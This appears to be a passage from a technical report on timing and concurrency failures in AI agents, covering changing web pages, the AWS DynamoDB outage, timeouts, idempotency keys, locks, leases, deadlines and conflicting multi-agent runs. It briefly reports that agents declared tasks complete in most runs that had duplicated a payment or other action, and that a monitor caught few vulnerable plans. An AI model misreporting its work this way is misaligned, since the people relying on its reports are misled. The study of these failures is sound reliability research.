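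With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 runs to about five. The starting figure is surprisingly low, since hand labelling found 55 of the 66 plans vulnerable. It is close to what the monitor would flag if it caught 14% of those 55 plans. The drop may therefore describe only the runs that the monitor detected, and it could have missed many more vulnerable runs. The shorter window is better evidence because it was timed directly.

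### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on DynWeb, their benchmark of 14 cases, nine on pages they built themselves and five on real websites. The pages changed in ordinary ways, such as loading an advertisement late or updating a price, and the changes fell into three groups.

| Change while the agent is planning | Example | Agents that failed |
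|---|---|---|
| Layout | A rotating banner moves on, and a different promotion appears where the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The real sites included the eBay and Amazon home pages, two pages with live prices, and a shared Google spreadsheet. They covered layout and data changes, and the same agents failed on them as on the constructed pages. Because the constructed pages were scheduled to change while agents were planning, the table shows how agents perform once a page has changed, not how often they would fail in daily use.

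Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted the layout changes because they act on elements in the page's underlying structure. They can still click a particular link after it has moved, much as a program can still use a file descriptor to reach a file after its folder is renamed. If the link has disappeared, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The seven other agents clicked at screen coordinates, so they clicked whatever had moved there. One of them, Midscene, reads the page's structure when deciding what to do but still clicks at coordinates, and it failed in every case.

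A reference to an element helps the agent find the right target, but it doesn't show whether the agent's reason for using that target still holds. The "buy" button is still there after the price rises, and the box for a login code still accepts text after the code has expired.

Jiang and colleagues added a check immediately before each action. It works as follows:

1. When the agent observes the page, the software starts recording changes to it. The browser reports elements that appear or disappear, edits to text and important attributes, and changes in the size of visible elements.
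2. The model plans its next action while the recording continues.
3. Just before the action, the software looks at the record.
4. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They tested this on a sample browser agent from OpenAI, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent failed at least once in every case. Adding a warning about page updates to the model's instructions brought no measurable improvement. The agent did not fail in any case with the check, which added less than 0.05 seconds to each round of planning and acting.

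A short gap remains between the final check and the action, because browsers offer no general way to perform both as a single step. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with about ten seconds of planning. Page updates during the gap caused two failures in one stress test of 1,000 trials and three in another.

The bigger practical problem is false alarms. The check ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but an unrelated advertisement or counter can still stop the agent. If such changes arrive every five seconds on average and planning takes ten seconds, the agent has only a 14% chance of finding the page unchanged, according to the formula for the window, so it might rarely get to act on a busy page. Checking only the fact behind the decision, such as whether the price is still below $600, would avoid many of these interruptions, but the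 software would need a way to identify that fact.

Cancelled actions also count as successes in the fall to zero failures. Cancelling prevents a purchase at the wrong price, but it does not log the user in when a code has expired. An agent that needs ten seconds to plan cannot use a code that lasts five, even if it retries. The check also detects only changes that reach the page. If a shop has sold its last item but the page has not refreshed, the record of changes will be empty.

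Another approach is to check again and continue. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, a method that refreshes its view of the page before each step, finds the target again, and confirms that earlier steps produced the state the next one needs. If an action has an unexpected effect, Veer abandons the remaining steps and plans new ones from the actual page.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

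A stale check contributed to a major cloud outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025, in software that did not use language models. AWS rents out computing services, including a database called DynamoDB. Customers' programs find the database through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of computers. DynamoDB has so many computers that AWS automated updates to its DNS records.

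According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the automation had two parts. A Planner regularly produced a new plan stating which addresses each name should lead to. Three Enactors, working independently in different locations for reliability, applied the plans. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the names, or endpoints, one at a time. The failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region unfolded like this:

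1. One Enactor made its check and began to apply a plan, but unusual delays forced it to keep retrying some of the endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now stale.
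6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. All the addresses for the endpoint disappeared.
7. The missing plan left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another update. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB through this endpoint. AWS restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., and customers recovered over the next 15 minutes as old cached answers expired. Other services that depended on DynamoDB had problems well into the afternoon.

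The automation applied each update as a transaction, so either all of its changes took effect together or none did. This kept Enactors from interfering with one another and leaving an endpoint with half of one plan and half of another. But the automation checked the plan's age before the updates rather than as part of them, so a complete update could still install an old plan. Each transaction could have rejected the old plan if it had compared that plan's age with the age of the one then in force.

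In both the clean-up and the storage plan's deletion step, one worker removes something because it appears unused while another is bringing it back into use. The clean-up relied on the assumption that old plans were no longer needed, which was reasonable as long as no Enactor fell far behind.

*AWS re:Invent 2025*, Kazuya's transcript of a talk by DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, gives further details. The unusual delay happened because one Enactor failed several times in a row to get a lock, a temporary exclusive claim on an endpoint. It waited before each retry and so fell further behind. The system could not recover by itself because each update had to save a pointer to the current plan, so that engineers could return to it, and the code could not handle a current plan that no longer existed.

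After the outage, the team built a mathematical model of the states the system could reach. The original design turned out to be correct, but the running code had gradually diverged from it in small ways, so a review of the design alone could have missed the fault. By 28 October, AWS had installed a fix in all its regions.

### Whether models notice that time has passed

An agent could avoid some stale checks by recognising that a result is old and fetching it again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests whether language models do this. Its 76 scenarios range from archives that hardly ever change to stock prices that change within seconds. In a typical conversation, the model looks something up for the user, some time passes, and the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it still held.

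Cheng and colleagues produced 1,864 conversations and gave each a short, a medium and a long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the model should call a tool again or answer directly in each version. The researchers removed the versions on which people were unsure, leaving 3,016. They scored 18 models by averaging how often a model called a tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people preferred that, so guessing would score 50%.

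Without timestamps on the messages, nothing in the text showed how much time had passed, and the best model scored just over 55%. With timestamps, larger models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models made more tool calls when they had timestamps, even when people thought the old answer was good enough. They also made more calls in longer conversations. The models may have been using the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed, although many messages can be exchanged in two minutes, and a short conversation can resume after a week.

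Reasoning before answering gave little or no improvement. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases and words about time, such as "date" or "hour", in 9 to 16%. In most cases, the models did not visibly consider how old the information was.

A general reminder that time was passing and the environment might change had little or no effect, much like the warning in the browser tests. Detailed instructions with examples of when to repeat a call helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training on the human preferences worked better. All the open models Cheng and colleagues trained improved greatly on scenarios they had not seen in training.

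The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *ChronoState* (2026) gives the model the elapsed time through a hidden numerical signal instead of text in the conversation, but it studies only the choice of action in a controlled setting, not a full agent carrying out a task. Cheng and colleagues measured agreement with people about when to look again, which is easier than knowing when a fact has changed. For example, people and models might both reasonably trust a two-minute-old list of unused volumes, even though another agent attached one of them a minute ago.

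## Acting too late or taking too long: timeouts, locks and late stops

Delay causes other problems besides old information. If a tool takes too long to reply, the agent may not know whether an action happened. An agent that holds a resource too long keeps others from working. An agent can also reason past a deadline, or receive an instruction to stop after it has sent its calls.

### What a timeout leaves open

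A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply. When it expires, the agent knows only that no reply has come. The request may never have reached the service, the work may still be running, or the service may have finished the work but the reply was lost.

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $500 for an invoice, and the first request gets stuck in a queue.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the charge |
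| 10:00:30 | The wait times out |
| 10:00:40 | The agent looks up the customer's charges and finds none |
| 10:00:50 | The agent sends the charge again |
| 10:00:52 | The service takes $500 and confirms it |
| 10:01:30 | The first request leaves the queue, and the service takes another $500 |

The agent checked before trying again, and the check was accurate. But it could not reveal what would happen to the first request, which determines how many times the customer pays:

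| First request | Agent gives up | Agent repeats without a key | Agent repeats with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | No charge | One charge | One charge |
| Done, reply lost | One charge | Two charges | One charge |
| Still running | One charge | Two charges | One charge |

The last column relies on an idempotency key, a unique string that the agent sends with the first request and every repeat. Leach explains how the service uses the key in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an article from the payments company Stripe. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the service processes the repeat normally. If the work stopped midway, the service resumes it. If the work finished, the service returns the saved result. In the timeline, the service would find at 10:01:30 that it had already completed a charge with this key, so it would not charge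 again.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats repeating a request as justified only if the service guarantees that a second request with the same key has no further effect, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An empty list of charges meets neither condition.

### Why checking and waiting fall short

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured how agents handle this uncertainty in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents weren't told whether a failed request had taken effect, and the experiment recorded every real change. When told to do everything exactly once, six of the stronger models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the runs where the request had taken effect but the reply was lost. They usually checked before retrying, and the check showed whether the action had already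 happened.

When the first request was delayed in transit and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%. In that case the agent sees no error and has no reason to check. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of all runs with a duplicate.

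A short proof in the same study shows that a more careful model would not solve the problem of late requests. The proof compares a request that has vanished with one that will take effect after a delay *d*. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. If the agent always completes the task within time *T* when the request has vanished, it must do so by sending the request again. When the request is only delayed, and *d* is longer than *T* plus the time a change takes to show up in a check, the agent sees the same evidence and also sends the request again. The original then takes effect as well.

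Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If every request takes effect within Δ seconds of being sent, or not at all, and changes become visible within λ seconds, the agent can wait Δ + λ seconds, check whether the request took effect, and safely repeat it if it didn't. With the 90-second delay, agents that waited 120 seconds succeeded in 99% of runs, while those that waited 60 seconds succeeded in 43%. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every service accepted keys, agents succeeded in 92% of runs in about one minute, without waiting.

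### Where idempotency keys fail

A key prevents a duplicate payment only if the first request carries it and every repeat uses the same one. Under late delivery, the study counted 432 repeats that reused the original key, and none caused a duplicate. In another 56 repeats, the first request had no key, and 68% of them caused a duplicate. The agent invented a new key for the repeat in two cases, and both caused duplicates.

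Some models can also fail to retry with the correct key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna an extra, invalid key after a timeout. When the extra key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the correct key in 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong one in 11 and left 19 unresolved. When it was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna retried correctly in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes under either label.

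It is safer for the runtime to create one key for each intended action and store it with the plan, but how it builds the key matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. Repeats within one wrapped call share that key. But if the agent crashes and another takes over, the new agent's identity produces a new key, and the customer could pay twice. Two genuine payments of the same amount within one time block would produce the same key, so the service might ignore the second.

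Services also delete old keys. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API can remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old. Stripe then treats a request with that key as new. An agent that times out, waits two days for a person to decide and then retries could therefore charge the customer again, even with the right key. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a stored key but changes the amount or another detail.

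Actions can also repeat without the agent's knowledge, because many software clients automatically resend requests that time out. When *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* added such a client, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. According to AWS documentation, a tool that lets programs resume after interruptions also reruns the interrupted step by default. For charging a card, AWS recommends running the step at most once, which avoids a double charge but can leave the customer unbilled. A reviewer who sees one payment step in a plan therefore has to find out how many times the software beneath the agent may run it.

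### Locks that nobody releases

The storage agent could avoid the stale check on volume A by locking each volume before listing it and keeping the lock until the deletion. But during a two-day wait for approval, the second agent would be unable to attach any of those volumes, and the failed service would stay down.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Wilson Lin, describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Agents of equal rank used a shared file to see what others were doing and claim tasks, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

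Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account of the same work, gives the figure as one to three agents and adds that more prompting did not help. Cursor later gave each worker its own copy of the code and one task at a time. These are a company's observations of its own system, not a controlled comparison, but they show that an agent can misuse a correct locking tool.

Some locks never appear in a plan because they are inside the tools that agents use. Lin points out that Git, which tracks versions of code, and Cargo, which builds programs in the Rust language, both use shared locks. These locks cause little trouble for one user but can hold up hundreds of agents on one machine. At one point, too many agents were running the same Git command at once.

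Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, used simpler locks for 16 agents. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and removed the file after merging and saving its work. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git made the second choose another. Carlini reports no stuck locks, but the procedure includes no expiry time. One agent accidentally killed the shell program running it. If that agent had held a task, its lock file would have remained until somebody else removed it.

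An agent could also hold a task for hours even when it had not crashed. Carlini found that Claude could not tell how long it had been working and, left alone, would spend hours running tests. To prevent this, Carlini added a quick option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

### When two agents wait for each other

With two or more locks, agents can deadlock, meaning that they block one another permanently, even if every agent intends to release its locks. Suppose the storage agent locks volume A and then needs the failed service's configuration file. The repair agent has locked that file and now needs volume A. Neither agent can finish because each is waiting for the other.

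A deadlock can depend on timing that changes from run to run. If the storage agent acquires both locks before the repair agent starts, they don't deadlock. Each agent's plan also looks sound on its own, because locking what it needs, doing the work and then releasing the locks is a reasonable procedure.

One way to prevent deadlocks is to make every agent acquire locks in the same order, for example always the volume before the file. A waiting agent then holds only locks that come earlier in the order than the one it wants. In a deadlock, agents wait in a circle, each for a lock that the next one holds. Under this rule, each of those locks would have to come later in the order than the one before it, all the way around the circle, which is impossible. The rule requires agents to know in advance which locks they will need, or to release later locks before requesting an earlier one. That can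 be difficult when an agent changes its plan as it works.

Another remedy is to let locks expire, so that a crashed or deadlocked agent cannot block others forever.

### Leases and fencing tokens

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server will not let anyone change it without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out.

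Short leases free resources sooner but require more renewals. If a computer reads a file *R* times per second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, one request to the server covers 1 + *Rt* reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second. At that rate, a ten-second lease covers about 9.6 reads, which cuts these requests to roughly a tenth, and a much longer lease would have saved little more.

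The holder also has slightly less time than the server grants:

usable time = granted time − time for the grant to arrive − allowance for clock error.

Ten seconds is very short for an agent, because a single model request can take longer. A longer lease avoids expiring during a request, but a crashed agent then blocks others for longer. The runtime could keep renewing a short lease while the model works. However, renewal shows only that the runtime is still running, so an agent stuck in a loop could hold the resource forever unless the total time is also limited.

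An expired lease does not stop its former holder from acting. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that acquires a lease, pauses until after the lease has expired, and then carries on as though the lease were still valid. Checking the expiry time just before writing does not solve this, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same fault, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

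His solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time somebody acquires the lock. The holder sends the number with every request, and the resource refuses any request whose number is lower than one it has already seen. This timeline uses Kleppmann's token numbers, with two agents and invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Agent 1 acquires a 30-second lease on a configuration file, with token 33 |
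| 10:00:05 | Agent 1 reads the file and asks its model for an edit |
| 10:00:30 | The lease expires while the model is still writing |
| 10:00:31 | Agent 2 acquires the lease, with token 34 |
| 10:00:32 | Agent 2 reads the file |
| 10:00:40 | Agent 2 saves its edit with token 34, and the storage service accepts it |
| 10:00:50 | Agent 1 finally has its edit and tries to save it with token 33 |
| 10:00:50 | The storage service refuses, because it has already seen 34 |

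If agents sent tokens only when writing, an edit could still be lost. Suppose agent 1 had sent its edit at 10:00:35, after agent 2 read the file but before agent 2 saved anything. The storage service would not yet have received token 34, so it would accept agent 1's edit, and agent 2 would unknowingly overwrite it five seconds later. Kleppmann recommends using tokens on every access under the lock. Agent 2 would then have sent token 34 with its read, and the service would have refused agent 1's edit.

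The resource has to check the tokens. A company can add that check to its own storage service, but an outside email provider that ignores tokens will still send a late message. Some locks don't need this protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent wasted work from locks that prevent damage. If one of Carlini's task locks failed, two agents might solve the same problem, which would cost money but wouldn't necessarily corrupt anything. But a failed lock on a file that both agents rewrite can destroy work.

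### Deadlines that pass while the model reasons

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Meta, keeps the clock running while the model writes, whereas many agent tests pause the environment until the model responds. The agent works on a simulated phone with 12 apps, such as email, a calendar and a taxi service, and messages can arrive before the model has finished.

In one time-sensitive task, the agent messages the colleagues its user is due to meet that day and asks who should order the cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent must order one itself. An automatic checker compares every change the agent makes with a correct sequence and verifies that it falls within an allowed period, so the agent can fail by ordering the right cab too late. According to *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), these tasks also test whether an agent knows when to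 wait.

The table compares scores on these tasks with scores on tasks that require a long sequence of changes without the emphasis on time. Each score is the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and reasoning level | Long sequences of changes | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
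| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 7.3 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5 did better on the long tasks but worse on the timed ones. Claude 4 Sonnet did not show this trade-off, perhaps because its thinking version took fewer steps, even though it wrote more at each one.

Froger and colleagues then repeated the timed tasks as though the models responded instantly. The score of GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0 to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 26.7%. Response time accounts for many of the failures, but about two-thirds or more of the attempts still failed when the delay was removed. Some tasks also required several actions at nearly the same time, which was difficult because the test program made only one call per step. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current ones miss deadlines, but any model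 that takes time to respond still faces a conflict between thinking longer and acting on time.

An agent can avoid some late actions by deciding in advance and having ordinary software act at the right moment. The software could wait three minutes, check for a reply and order the cab without another model request. It should do the check itself, because a colleague may have replied after the agent decided.

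### Stopping, cancelling and undoing

Suppose the storage agent has begun deleting 40 volumes when the owner notices a mistake and presses "stop". Stopping the agent prevents it from making further calls. What happens to a particular volume depends on how far its deletion has got:

| Deletion when the stop arrives | Effect of stopping the agent | What could still save the data |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The deletion never happens | Nothing more is necessary |
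| Sent, waiting in a queue | None | A cancellation that reaches the service before the work starts |
| Running | None | A cancellation, if the service allows one at this stage |
| Finished | None | Restoring a completed backup |

A cancellation is a separate request that races against the work it is meant to stop, so the service may accept it and finish the deletion anyway. The cancellation request can also time out, leaving the agent unable to tell whether it worked. The agent needs to check the final status of each deletion before telling the owner that the volumes are safe. Subagents and background commands that keep running after the main agent ends need to be stopped separately.

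Undoing a finished action often leaves some of its effects in place. A restored volume may lack changes made after the backup, and apologizing for an email does not unsend it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer did pay twice for a while. The study also lets requests already in transit take effect after the agent has finished, as real services would.

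A correction can arrive too late in the same way. The agent program in Gaia2 adds new messages to the context before each model request, so a message that arrives while the model is writing a call cannot influence that call. If a request takes ten seconds and the owner sends a correction after one, the agent will not see it for another nine, and the runtime may send a call based on the old instruction as soon as the request finishes. The runtime can reduce this risk by checking for a stop or correction just before it sends each call, but it cannot take back calls it has already sent.

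Gaia2 includes tasks in which new information changes what the user needs, such as a friend suggesting another time to view a property. Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking completed 42.1% of these tasks, and GPT-5 with high reasoning completed 40.4%. The scores measure whether agents adapt, not how quickly they can stop work in progress.

Fencing tokens can also help with late stops. If pressing "stop" raises the lowest token number that a storage service accepts, the service can refuse requests from the old plan that arrive afterward. It cannot reverse requests it has already carried out.

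### How one long step affects the others

In the fencing timeline, a single slow model request causes three deviations. Agent 1's editing step takes too long, so it tries to save too late, after its lease has expired. Agent 2 starts too early, before agent 1 has finished. An analyst who considered only the editing step might record "too long" on the worksheet, with a 20-second delay as the consequence.

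To find the other two deviations, a reviewer has to compare how long each step takes with how long everything it relies on stays valid. If a protection starts at time *s* and lasts for *L*, an action that relies on it must take effect before *s* + *L*. In the example, *L* is 30 seconds and agent 1 tries to save after 50 seconds. For a Stripe payment, *L* may be 24 hours from the first request, and the last possible retry must fall within that time.

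Other steps need a minimum length. In the earlier backup example, the owner approved the deletion 15 minutes before the backup would have finished. A two-day wait would have left time for the backup, but the list of unused volumes would have been two days old. Asking the owner to respond faster would keep the list more current but make it more likely that the backup is unfinished, so the right length for the approval step depends on both the listing and the backup.

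## Before and after when several agents share the same state

When a second agent works on the same volumes, the order of steps across the two plans matters too, and neither plan specifies it.

### Which steps have an order

Each agent performs its own steps one after another, so those steps have a clear order. Two agents have two such sequences, and nothing combines them into one. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport worked out what "before" can still mean in this situation in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). The paper concerns computer processes that exchange messages, but agents fit the same description. Step *x* happened before step *y* if:

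1. the same agent performs both, and *x* comes first;
2. *x* sends a message and *y* receives it; or
3. a chain of such links leads from *x* to *y*.

Two steps are concurrent if no chain connects them in either direction, even if they happen at different times. Suppose the storage agent lists the unused volumes at 10:00, the repair agent attaches volume A at 10:05, and the two agents have no contact. The listing came first, but nothing made the repair agent wait for it. On another day, the repair agent could attach the volume at 9:59, before the listing, with both agents still following their plans.

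Shared state can also connect the two sequences. The service that stores a file counts as one more process, and the agents' requests and its replies are messages. If one agent reads a value that another wrote, the write happened before the read. If one agent waits for another to release a lock, everything the releasing agent did while holding the lock happened before anything the waiting agent does while holding it.

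An agent receives a message, like a delayed tool result, only when the message enters the model's context. Anything the agent does before then is concurrent with the message, even if another agent sent it an hour earlier.

### Lost updates and stale reads

An interleaving is a particular order in which several agents' steps take effect. Some interleavings do damage even though each agent works correctly.

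Suppose a shared file lists the volumes that nobody may delete, and at first it contains only volume D. The owner asks the storage agent to add E, and the repair agent tries to protect F. Each agent reads the file, adds a name and saves the whole file.

| Time | Storage agent | Repair agent | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the list | | D |
| 10:00:05 | | Reads the list | D |
| 10:00:20 | | Saves the list with F added | D, F |
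| 10:00:25 | | Reads the list again and finds F | D, F |
| 10:00:40 | Saves the list with E added | | D, E |

F is no longer protected, and neither agent has detected this. This is a lost update, in which one agent silently overwrites another's change because both started from the same earlier version. The repair agent checked its work, and the check was correct at the time. If each agent reads once and then saves once, the four steps can occur in six orders. Both names survive only in the two orders where one agent saves before the other reads. A tool that added a single name to the current list, instead of replacing the whole file, would have kept both names in any order.

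In a stale read, an agent acts on a value that another agent has changed since the first one read it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for concurrency control in systems of several agents, give an example from programming. One agent is writing a new feature in the file main.py, using a function from utils.py. Another agent is tidying utils.py and renames the function. This timeline adds times and a search to their example:

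| Time | Feature agent | Tidying agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads utils.py and finds the function f_A | |
| 10:00:10 | | Searches for other files that use f_A and finds none |
| 10:00:30 | | Renames f_A to func_A |
| 10:01:00 | Saves main.py, which uses f_A | |

The program now refers to a function that doesn't exist. The agents changed different files, so neither overwrote the other's work, and Git would merge the two changes without reporting a conflict.

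A stale read can be harmless. If the tidying agent had searched again at 10:02, it would have found the outdated name in main.py and corrected it. The program broke because each agent looked before the other made its change.

### The canary with the bad image

Lyu and colleagues recorded a fault with this structure on a live cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across a group of computers. A "deployment" specifies which program to run and how many copies, and an "image" is a packaged version of the program. A faulty update had left three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation, on a bad image.

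Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image, a task taken from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft test suite for agents that repair cloud services. Lyu and colleagues added a second agent, Agent B, which had to prepare a canary release of geo (a separate deployment that takes a small share of live traffic). Agent B was to read geo's current image and create a deployment called geo-canary that used the same image and ran no copies until the next release.

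| Seconds | Step | What the agents know | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update takes effect | | Three deployments have the bad image |
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments | A knows of three to repair | Unchanged |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image as its model | Unchanged |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary | A's list does not include the canary | Four deployments have the bad image |
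| 8.2 | A repairs the three on its list | B still has the old reading of geo | Only the canary has the bad image |

Both agents reported success. The canary had no copies running, so it raised no alarm, and the bad image would have reached users at the next release.

If the agents had run one after the other, either order would have given the right result:

| Order | What happens | Canary's image |
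|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A repairs geo, and B copies the repaired image | Good |
| B, then A | B copies the bad image, and A finds four faulty deployments and repairs them all | Good |
| The measured run | B copies the bad image after A has made its list | Bad |

The agents never changed the same object. A changed three existing deployments, and B created a new one. Lyu and colleagues point out that a common way to prevent conflicts is to divide up the writes, for example by telling each agent in a coding team to edit separate files. This run followed that rule and still went wrong, because the rule does not cover what agents read. B copied something that A was about to change, and A relied on a list that B was about to extend.

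Lyu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that no stronger model would have acted differently because every step was correct when the agent took it. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A decided that it was outside the incident. A more thorough agent could have looked at the canary's image. That would still have depended on luck, because if B had created the canary a moment after the closing check, A would have had nothing to notice.

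### Serializable runs and dependency cycles

A parallel run is serializable if its outcome equals that of running the agents one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues require that every read return what it would have returned in that order, and that every object end in the state the same order would have produced. The canary run fails both requirements whichever agent goes first.

Comparing a run with every possible order soon becomes impractical, so database theory offers a shortcut. Two steps by different agents conflict if they involve the same object and at least one of them changes it. For every conflict, draw an arrow from the agent whose step came first to the agent whose step came second. There are three types of conflict:

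- one agent writes an object, and the other then reads it;
- both agents write the same object;
- one agent reads an object, and the other then writes it.

To match the actual run, a serial order should keep every conflicting pair in the order in which it occurred. An arrow from A to B therefore means that A should go first. The canary run has arrows in both directions:

- A → B, because A listed the deployments before B added one.
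- B → A, because B read geo's image before A changed it.

Each agent read something that the other changed afterward, so each would have to come before the other in a serial order. The arrows representing these two constraints form a cycle, and no serial order can satisfy both.

The first arrow, from A to B, is easy to overlook. It exists because A read the list of deployments before B added the canary to it. An analyst who compared just the deployments each agent used would find that they shared geo. That gives only the arrow from B to A, which suggests that the run was equivalent to B followed by A. The cycle appears only if the list itself counts as an object.

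If the graph has no cycle, the agents can be ordered so that every arrow points forward. Running them one at a time in that order would keep each conflicting pair of operations in its original order, so every read would return the same value and every object would end in the same state. The run is therefore serializable. This assumes that an agent does the same thing whenever it reads the same values, which a language model may not do.

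A cycle can appear even when nothing went wrong. Suppose agent 1 reads a setting, agent 2 replaces it, agent 1 replaces it again, and agent 3 then sets the final value. The arrows between agents 1 and 2 form a cycle, but no agent reads the two intermediate values, so the result is the same as if the agents had run one at a time in numerical order.

The earlier examples contain cycles too. In the lost update, the storage agent read the list before the repair agent saved it, and the repair agent saved it before the storage agent did. With the renamed function, the feature agent read utils.py before the tidying agent changed it, and the tidying agent searched main.py before the feature agent changed it. In the storage plan, the storage agent found volume A unused before the repair agent attached it, and the repair agent attached it before the storage agent deleted it.

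Serializability accepts any serial order, but users may prefer one over another. Running the whole storage plan first would delete volume A, and the repair agent would then have to restore the backup or find another disk. The two plans would not interleave, but the failed service would stay down longer. If the company wants the repair to come first, somebody has to specify that order.

### How many failures are about timing

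The canary run shows that the fault can happen but doesn't measure how often. Lyu and colleagues designed ten pairs of tasks to collide, and agents without coordination got only 13% of trials right. Agents with ordinary workloads might collide much less often.

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures blamed on poor communication or coordination are really concurrency faults, and they attribute failure rates from other studies to such faults. Two of these rates come from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper that shares three authors with the position paper. Another comes from MAST, an audit of failed runs in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025).

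| Failure | Study | Rate | Cause according to Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit an answer too soon | Silo-Bench | 37.2% | Nothing makes the agents wait for one another |
| Agents submit different answers | Silo-Bench | 29.9% | Conflicting states at the same time |
| Misalignment between agents | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |

These labels can be tested by asking whether the failure would disappear if the agents took turns, each starting only after the previous one had finished. The canary fault would disappear, but for most of the failures in the table the answer is doubtful or unknown.

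Silo-Bench splits the data for a problem among 2 to 100 agents. In one simple task, each agent has some of the numbers and the team has to find the largest. The agents work in rounds, and what an agent writes in one round becomes visible to the others in the next. A run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer. No agent can change another's share of the data, so an agent's own numbers never go out of date.

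Submitting too soon is a timing error of the kind discussed earlier, where an agent acts before it has the evidence it needs. In one task, an agent answered 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. Making agents wait for the missing messages might prevent some of these errors, so the label is partly justified, but no agent changed or overwrote anything in this case.

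The label fits less well when agents give different answers. Silo-Bench records a "consensus failure" whenever the agents in a run submit different answers, whatever the reason. In one run with 100 agents, 86 submitted the answer 146 and the others gave 11 different values. Missing messages or bad arithmetic could explain this. In 28.6% of the runs they classified, Liu and colleagues found agents that had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. They conclude that reasoning is the main weakness, because agents actively exchange information but then fail to combine it.

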